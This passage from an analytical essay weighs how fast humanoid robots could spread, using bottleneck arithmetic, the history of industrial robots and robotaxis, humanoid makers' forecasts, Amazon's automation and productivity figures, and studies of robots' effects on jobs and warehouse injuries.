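Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that finding a bottleneck should only start the analysis. If AI discovers drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, the next question is how to speed up the trials. By the same reasoning, slow safety approval for humanoids would be a problem to work on, not proof that robots must spread slowly.

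Economists who stress bottlenecks make a more mathematical argument. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work, and robots take over 95 of them. If people still have to do the other five, the same workforce can make at most 100/5 = 20 times as much, however fast and cheap the robots become. In general, if people must still do a share *b* of the original work, output can grow by at most a factor of 1/*b*:

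| Share of work left to people | Maximum growth in output | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × | 1 |
| 20% | 5 × | 2.3 |
| 5% | 20 × | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100 × | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 × | 10 |

Binder uses the same arithmetic to argue that bottlenecks matter little. Growing 20-fold would already transform the economy, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks.

But this limit of 20 assumes that everyone the robots replace can move to the remaining tasks. If only the original specialists could do them, output could not grow at all until more people had trained. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile that needs a person for the 1% of the work its robots can't do, which a spare worker in another country can't provide. Semiconductor factories have a similar problem because their staff know things about particular machines that aren't in any textbook. Lee thinks that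 if those workers disappeared, everyone else might need decades to restart the factories.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, replies in the same interview that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. More capable systems could also learn it through trial and error.

Labour is unlikely to be the main limit on making the first tens of millions of humanoids. Denain and Rivière estimate that building factories for 10 million a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. Other industries could easily supply that many. The limit of 1/*b* applies to the whole economy, and robot production is more likely to run short of particular parts or specialists first.

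### Does software progress carry over to bodies?

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and predicting how objects move. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded using hooks with no sense of touch. Cotra also thinks that poor control limits humanoids more than poor hardware does.

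These examples show that simple hands can do a great deal under skilled control, but not that robots can do it cheaply enough for a warehouse. A nuclear laboratory will accept slow work if the alternative is exposing someone to radiation, but a warehouse has a much cheaper alternative in ordinary human labor.

Lee's main objection is the cost of keeping robots running. A prototype might work for an hour or two per charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Tesla's trouble with Optimus's hands supports this. But Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

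How quickly a robot pays for itself depends heavily on its hardware. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked at 40% of human speed for 17 hours a day and needed three hours of an attendant's time a day, as in the earlier example of a robot that stops once an hour, payback would take about nine months. That is still quick, but it assumes a $30,000 price, and the robot would have to last well beyond nine months to be worth buying.

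Skilled people could test this by operating humanoids remotely for many full shifts. If the robots did well, better AI could let existing hardware do a lot of work. If they wore out, better control alone would not be enough. If they worked slowly, the result would be harder to interpret, because remote control adds delays and gives the operator little sense of touch.

The two sides disagree less about the speed of growth than it seems. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype with human abilities and 100 million to a billion affordable robots. If annual output doubled every year from 50,000, makers would have built a total of 100 million robots in ten years. The larger disagreement is about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as that prototype, and whether growth would then speed up. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that, within ten years, AI and robots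 will be able to maintain and expand themselves without any people. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at under 10%.

### Can AI speed up design and construction?

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles to automation, such as slow factory construction and regulation. Smarter AI researchers might ease a computing shortage by using the same chips more efficiently, but this wouldn't make concrete set faster or a grinding machine arrive sooner. To overcome the obstacles to automation, *AI 2027* relies on waived rules, trillions of dollars of investment and workers who follow detailed AI instructions.

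AI could shorten the design work, but the other steps in getting a robot to customers limit the time saved. Suppose a redesigned robot takes 24 months to reach customers: 8 for design, 6 for wear tests, 6 to equip the factory and 4 to install the first robots. If AI cuts the design work to one month, the total falls only to 17 months. If AI also halves the time for the other steps, the total falls to 9 months.

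Some of those steps could well become faster. Better simulations might identify weak parts before anyone builds them, and AI could manage many construction projects at once. Reducer production is easier to expand than computer chip production, because it doesn't require clean rooms and allows much looser tolerances. Denain and Rivière expect Chinese suppliers to expand quickly, since they work close to the robot makers and accept lower profits.

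AI might help even more by designing work that doesn't need humanoids. Binder suggests attaching tools directly to robotic arms, so that no hand has to grip them. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that machines can make more machines without "hordes of robots building more robots". Amazon's stowing machine is an early example. This approach would make a shortage of humanoid parts less important, but each specialised machine would need its own design and factory.

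### Can customers reorganise fast enough?

In the 1980s, General Motors tried to build a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, that would run without people. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*, the robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit bumpers properly, costs ran far over budget, and GM eventually closed the factory. Today's AI could probably tell the models apart, but most factories still use few robots. In 2024, manufacturers worldwide had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers.

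Binder thinks slow adoption would cause a delay of a few years at most, because an AI worker that learned a job like a skilled new employee would require less reorganisation than a new kind of machine. Binder also thinks restrictions on robots would be hard to sustain, since places that allowed robots would grow richer than those that didn't. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that employers, courts and regulators still have to decide what such a worker may do, and that smarter AI doesn't by itself speed up those decisions.

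Robot makers could avoid part of this problem by being their own first customers. A new factory or special economic zone can be designed for robots from the start, with no old layout to change and few outsiders to protect. The feedback loop could begin before ordinary warehouses had reorganised. Investors would still need to believe that other customers would eventually buy the output, unless a government paid for it.

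Agility expects to spend $15,000 deploying each robot. At that rate, deploying 10 million humanoids a year would cost $150 billion annually. AI could take over much of the mapping and programming, and a robot that understood a spoken explanation of its job might need very little of either. Moving equipment, changing safety barriers and retraining staff would still take time at each customer's site.

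## How fast did earlier robots spread, and what did they change?

Industrial robots took about 25 years to go from their first use in a factory to wide use in car plants. Robotaxis first carried a passenger without a driver in 2015, and the largest American fleet still has only about 4,000 cars. Humanoid makers have mostly promised too much too soon, although some analysts' forecasts of shipments have been too low. Studies of how robots affect jobs have conflicting results, partly because companies that install robots often grow while their competitors shrink.

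### Electric motors, factory arms and robotaxis

| Technology | First working use | Wide use | Years | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | Early 1880s | Half of factory power by about 1919 | More than 35 | Buildings laid out for steam power |
| Industrial robots | 1961 | Car plants in the mid-1980s | About 25 | Engineers had to specify every movement in advance |
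| Robotaxis | 2015 | Not yet | 11 so far | Proving safety, then expanding city by city |

Edison opened his first American power station in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, which drove each machine by a belt. Many early users of electricity replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shaft, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build cheaper single-storey factories. Most owners waited until their old buildings wore out before making this change.

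Humanoids are meant to fit into existing buildings, which would avoid this delay. But a humanoid that takes over a person's station leaves the layout unchanged, a bit like the large motor that was easy to install on the old shaft. Amazon got much more out of its carriers by designing warehouses around them.

General Motors installed the first assembly-line robot, a Unimate, in Trenton, New Jersey, in 1961, according to The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. The robot unloaded a die-casting press. In 1975, people still did most of the work on car production lines, and the automation boom was about a decade away, according to The Engineer's *This week in 1975*.

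Ayres and Miller (1981), in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, collected estimates of the number of robots in the United States. The growth rates below are calculated from their figures, with a recent worldwide figure for comparison:

| Period | Robots in use | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1970, United States | 1 to 200 | 1.2 years |
| 1970–1974, United States | 200 to 1,200 | 1.8 years |
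| 1974–1980, United States | 1,200 to 4,000 | 3.5 years |
| 2018–2025, worldwide | To 5 million | Just under 7 years |

The early counts are rough. For the end of 1980, for example, one source estimated 3,200 robots and another 4,000. But growth clearly slowed as the fleet got larger, even after the robots' controls improved. Cincinnati Milacron began selling the first robot controlled by a minicomputer in 1974, but very few of the robots in use in 1981 had computer control, though the recession of the mid-1970s probably also held back sales.

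Ayres and Miller thought the main limit on robots was that someone had to specify the whole task in advance. Picking standard parts out of a bin was "trivially easy for humans" and extremely hard for a robot. Robots also averaged only about 400 hours between failures, or five weeks of two-shift work. Carmakers bought them anyway, because spot welding and loading presses were repetitive enough for robots to do. At the start of 1981, six companies owned almost 30% of American robots, and three were in the car industry.

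Japan had more than 11,000 comparable robots by then, nearly three times as many as the United States, although Americans had invented them. Both countries had access to the technology, so something else must have made the difference. China has a similar lead today. It installed 354,000 of the roughly 600,000 industrial robots that factories added in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, growing about 7% a year from its 2026 forecast.

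After 64 years, robots are still sparse in most factories. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) give a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, and 1,066 in South Korea. The federation calls 152 a new peak, but The Economist gave 177 for 2024, so the two figures are probably based on different counts of employees.

#### Robotaxis

Robotaxis are a closer comparison, since they also depend on AI that must handle unfamiliar situations around people. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, gave a blind man a ride alone through Austin, Texas, in October 2015. Five years later, it opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in May 2025 and 4,000 by October 2026, so its fleet doubled about once a year.

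Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), which would require doubling the fleet about every six months. Its interim target is 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling in ten weeks. Waymo has recently borrowed $5 billion, so money is less of an obstacle than it was.

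Adding robotaxis does not always increase the number of rides. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses data that Waymo must file with the state regulator. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California than in the second quarter but gave 3% fewer rides, and they had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and some of the empty driving may have been preparation for new areas. September was still a record month, with 1.53 million rides, 50% more than a year earlier.

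According to the filing, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 206 miles. At an average of 15 to 20 miles an hour, that is once every 10 to 14 hours of driving. Waymo reached this rate only after many years of driving on public roads, and its cars do not have to pick up objects. Humanoid makers do not publish how often their robots need human help.

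Robotaxi companies also have to wait for regulatory approval. In mid-August, California's regulator let Waymo expand across 18 counties, up from five in its previous filing. A warehouse operator doesn't need this kind of approval for each new building, so humanoids could spread faster than robotaxis once they work well. But humanoids would have to learn many jobs, whereas every Waymo car does the same one.

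### The record of humanoid forecasts

Elon Musk has been right about when Tesla would have a prototype and wrong about when Optimus would do useful work:

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 |
| April 2024 | Useful work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, and possibly outside sales by the end of 2025 | No material factory work by January 2026, no outside deliveries by December 2026 |
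| March 2025 | About 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | A few hundred in 2025, several hundred a week by August 2026 |
| October 2026 | Outside deliveries in 2027 | Tesla now expects them around the end of 2027 |

Tesla will badly miss the target of 50,000 robots for 2026. Even building 1,000 a week from the start of August would have added only about 22,000 by the end of the year.

In April 2024, Optimus deliveries to outside customers were forecast to be 20 months away. In October 2026, 30 months later, they were forecast to be 14 months away, so the wait had shrunk by one month for every five that passed. At that rate, the first outside deliveries would come about 70 months after October 2026, in 2032. This extrapolation from two dates is crude and probably too pessimistic, because Tesla now has a production line and had none in 2024. Owens says the first customers would use Optimus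 for industrial work. That will be a harder test of the robot than shows or research.

When Agility announced its Oregon factory in 2023, it expected to be able to build hundreds of robots in the first year and to deliver the first ones to customers in 2024. Its Digit robot began paid work at GXO that year, but Agility appears to have sold only a handful of robots since then.

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in early 2025 that the company could ship 100,000 robots over four years. It shipped at most a few hundred in the first year. At its stated capacity of 12,000 robots a year, Figure's factory could make only 48,000 in four years, so the company would have to expand it to reach 100,000.

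#### Forecasts that were too low

Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's humanoid shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments worldwide in the first nine months of the year. If customers in China bought 78% of them, as IDC found for the first half, China had already taken almost 30,000 by the end of September, more than the old forecast for the whole year.

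The new forecast is harder to judge because it is unclear which robots it covers. If it covers robots sold in China, customers there would have to buy about 20,000 in the last quarter, compared with about 12,500 in the third. If it covers all robots made by Chinese companies, the companies would have to ship about 14,000 in the last quarter, slightly fewer than they shipped in the third.

Analysts have underestimated ordinary factory robots too. The International Federation of Robotics expected installations to grow 6% in 2025, to 575,000, but they grew 11%, to more than 600,000, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026).

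Forecasts of humanoid shipments have sometimes been too low, but makers' forecasts of useful work have been much too optimistic. Most of the robots shipped beyond the forecasts went to buyers who don't need them to finish a warehouse shift. Makers also have a reason to give early dates, since they are raising money and recruiting.

The federation counts humanoids more narrowly than most. It puts sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), and describes these robots as intended for commercial work outside research and entertainment. It says most current uses are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. Companies sold 117,500 service robots for transport and logistics that year, about 17 times as many.

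### What Amazon's packages per employee measure

Amazon shipped about 175 packages per employee in 2015 and about 3,870 in 2024, a 22-fold increase that articles about its robots often cite. The figures come from a Wall Street Journal analysis, which Low (2025) reproduces in *Amazon's Warehouse Robots Will Soon Outnumber Human Employees*. Most of the increase has little to do with how much a warehouse worker gets done, although the Journal called it "an indication of the company’s productivity gains".

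According to the note under the Journal's chart, the package count includes only those Amazon handled from end to end in the United States, while the employee count includes everyone who works for Amazon worldwide, including in its offices. In 2015 Amazon gave most of its American parcels to UPS, the postal service and other carriers, so those parcels were not counted. Amazon has since built its own delivery network, and the packages it delivers are counted even though most of the drivers work for contractors and are missing from the employee total.

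The ratio is

*R* = *f* × *N* / *E*

where *N* is the number of packages Amazon sells in the United States, *f* is the share it delivers itself, and *E* is its worldwide workforce. If *f* rose from 4% to 80% and nothing else changed, *R* would rise 20-fold without anyone in a warehouse working faster.

The totals suggest that something like this happened. Amazon had 341,400 employees at the end of 2016, about 50% more than a year earlier, according to Quartz's *Amazon’s massive fleet of robots hasn’t slowed down its employment of humans*. That gives about 230,000 in 2015. Multiplying by the packages per employee gives

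- 2015: 230,000 × 175 ≈ 40 million packages
- 2024: 1.56 million × 3,870 ≈ 6 billion packages

Amazon's own deliveries grew about 150-fold, while its sales grew sixfold, from $107 billion to $638 billion. Sales per employee fell by about 12% before adjusting for inflation. Sales per employee is also a poor measure of warehouse productivity, because it includes cloud computing and because Amazon took on delivery work that other companies used to do. A useful measure would be the number of items handled per hour of work in similar buildings with and without robots, but Amazon does not publish this.

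Amazon's average number of employees per building fell from a peak of 1,000 in 2020 to 670 in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2025). This is somewhat better evidence that Amazon needs fewer people, but the company has also opened many small sites for same-day delivery, which would lower the average even if the large warehouses had kept all their staff.

### The plan to avoid hiring

For years, Amazon's robot fleet and workforce grew together. In 2016, both grew by about 50%, and Quartz suggested that robots may have contributed to the hiring by making shipping cheaper, which brought in more orders. But Amazon had about 1.6 million employees at the end of 2021 and slightly fewer at the end of 2024, even though its robot fleet grew a great deal in that time. Robots are not the only explanation, because Amazon had hired very quickly during the pandemic.

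In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal documents from Amazon's robotics team. The team projected that automation would let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and save about 30 cents on each item. By 2033, Amazon expected to sell twice as many products, and the number of avoided hires would pass 600,000, about half its current American workforce. The team's long-term goal was to automate 75% of operations.

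Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy, and that it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season. That hiring is consistent with the plan, because many of the jobs are temporary and the plan covers Amazon's staffing needs over several years. But Amazon is right that one team's target is not a company decision, and a robotics team has a reason to make its savings look large.

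"Avoided hires" are also different from layoffs. The number of avoided hires depends on an estimate of how many people Amazon would have needed without the robots, which nobody can observe. Because many warehouse workers leave every year, Amazon could reduce its staff a good deal without dismissing anyone. The people who would lose out are those it would otherwise have hired.

The warehouse in Shreveport is the model for the plan. According to the documents, it employed about a quarter fewer people in 2024 than it would have without automation. Amazon emphasises that Shreveport's robots require 30% more employees in maintenance, reliability and engineering. Both claims can be true. Suppose a conventional warehouse has 1,000 workers, 50 of them in those technical jobs. The automated one would have 750 workers, 65 of them technical, so it would gain 15 technical jobs and lose 265 others.

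Some workers do move into better-paid jobs. Low's article describes Neisha Cruz, who picked items for five years in Connecticut and now monitors mobile robots across the country from an office in Arizona, for about 2.5 times her starting pay. One example cannot show what happens to most workers' pay. Amazon says it has trained more than 700,000 people since 2019, but not all of that training involved robots, and the figure does not show how many of those people got better-paid jobs.

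### Factory robots and local jobs

The best-known evidence of job losses is *Robots and Jobs* (2020), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They covered the years 1990 to 2007. Nobody had counted robots in each area, so they estimated its exposure from the industries it already had:

*X* = Σ *s*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ

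where *s*ᵢ is the share of the area's workers in industry *i* before the period began, and *r*ᵢ is the number of robots that industry added per thousand workers, adjusted for the industry's growth. Economists call this a shift-share design. An area with 10% of its workers in an industry that added 20 robots per thousand, and the rest in industries that added none, has an exposure of 2.

A simple comparison could mislead if American industries bought robots because they were already in trouble. To isolate the part of American robot adoption that came from better technology, Acemoglu and Restrepo used adoption by the same industries in five European countries, which were ahead of the United States in using robots.

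For each additional robot per thousand workers, the share of the population with a job fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by 0.77% in exposed areas compared with other areas. The estimated national effects are smaller, at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%, because other parts of the country gain from cheaper goods. The national fall in employment is equivalent to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot.

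This number does not carry over to warehouses. At 3.3 jobs per robot, Amazon's million robots would have eliminated 3.3 million jobs, more than twice its workforce. A factory arm that welds car bodies replaces far more labour than a carrier that saves a picker some walking. The national estimate also depends on assumptions about trade between areas, because comparing areas cannot reveal an effect that all of them share.

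*Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) summarises several studies from other countries that found different results. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots destroyed manufacturing jobs but that new jobs in business services kept total local employment from falling. In France and Spain, companies that bought robots grew at the expense of their competitors. The Spanish study, by Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), found that adopters increased output by 20–25% within four years and added jobs.

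A company's employment record is therefore weak evidence of how robots affect total employment. If a company with robots hires 100 people while its rivals lay off 150, a study of the whole area would find a loss of 50 jobs, but a study of only the companies that adopted robots would find a gain. Amazon's record has the same limitation, because some of its growth in the 2010s came from sales it took from shops.

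The evidence for productivity gains is more consistent. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. At that rate, robots would have raised output per hour by about 5% over the 14 years, a valuable gain but far smaller than the tenfold increases in some forecasts of an AI-driven economy. Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it declined.

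All of these studies cover older industrial robots, mostly in factories. A robot that could switch between many jobs might have a larger effect, because displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move into.

### Injuries in Amazon's warehouses

In factories, robots seem to make work safer. Gihleb and colleagues (2022) found that work-related injuries fell in the United States and Germany as companies adopted robots. The evidence from Amazon is more mixed:

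| Source | Finding for sites with robots |
|---|---|
| Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions | 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% more than at other Amazon sites |
| Amazon | Lower rates of recordable and lost-time injuries in 2022 than at its other sites |
| Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran | 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones |

The unions' figures appear in OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*, and Amazon has published its own comparison. The unions and Amazon both have an interest in the result. Academics conducted the third study, which covers more than 140 Amazon warehouses, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

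Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a serious injury. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran classed an injury as severe if the worker missed work, for example because of a broken bone. They classed sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that led only to lighter duties as non-severe. The unions counted both kinds as serious. Suppose a conventional site has three of each per 100 workers. With robots, it would have 1.8 severe injuries and 5.3 non-severe ones. The total would rise from 6 to 7.1, so the unions would report that the site had become more dangerous, while Amazon could truthfully report fewer injuries that made workers miss work.

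This does not explain everything. The unions' 54% would require a conventional site to have about four times as many non-severe injuries as severe ones. Amazon's claim that all recordable injuries were lower in 2022 is hard to reconcile with a 77% rise in non-severe injuries. Conditions may have changed between 2019 and 2022, and sites with robots differ from the others in size, age and the goods they handle.

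The faster pace probably explains the extra strains. Pickers who no longer have to walk spend nearly the whole shift reaching, lifting and scanning. The news organisation Reveal found that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones, according to Carrier Management (2020). In online posts the academics analysed, workers at robotic sites called the job less physically exhausting, but some reported targets two or three times as high, along with boredom and burnout. Non-severe injuries rose most during busy periods such as Prime Day.

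Amazon could therefore prevent some of these injuries without changing the robots, by setting lower targets or moving people between tasks during a shift. Either would reduce the productivity gain. If each picker handles two to three times as many items and has 77% more non-severe injuries, non-severe injuries per item fall by 12–41%.
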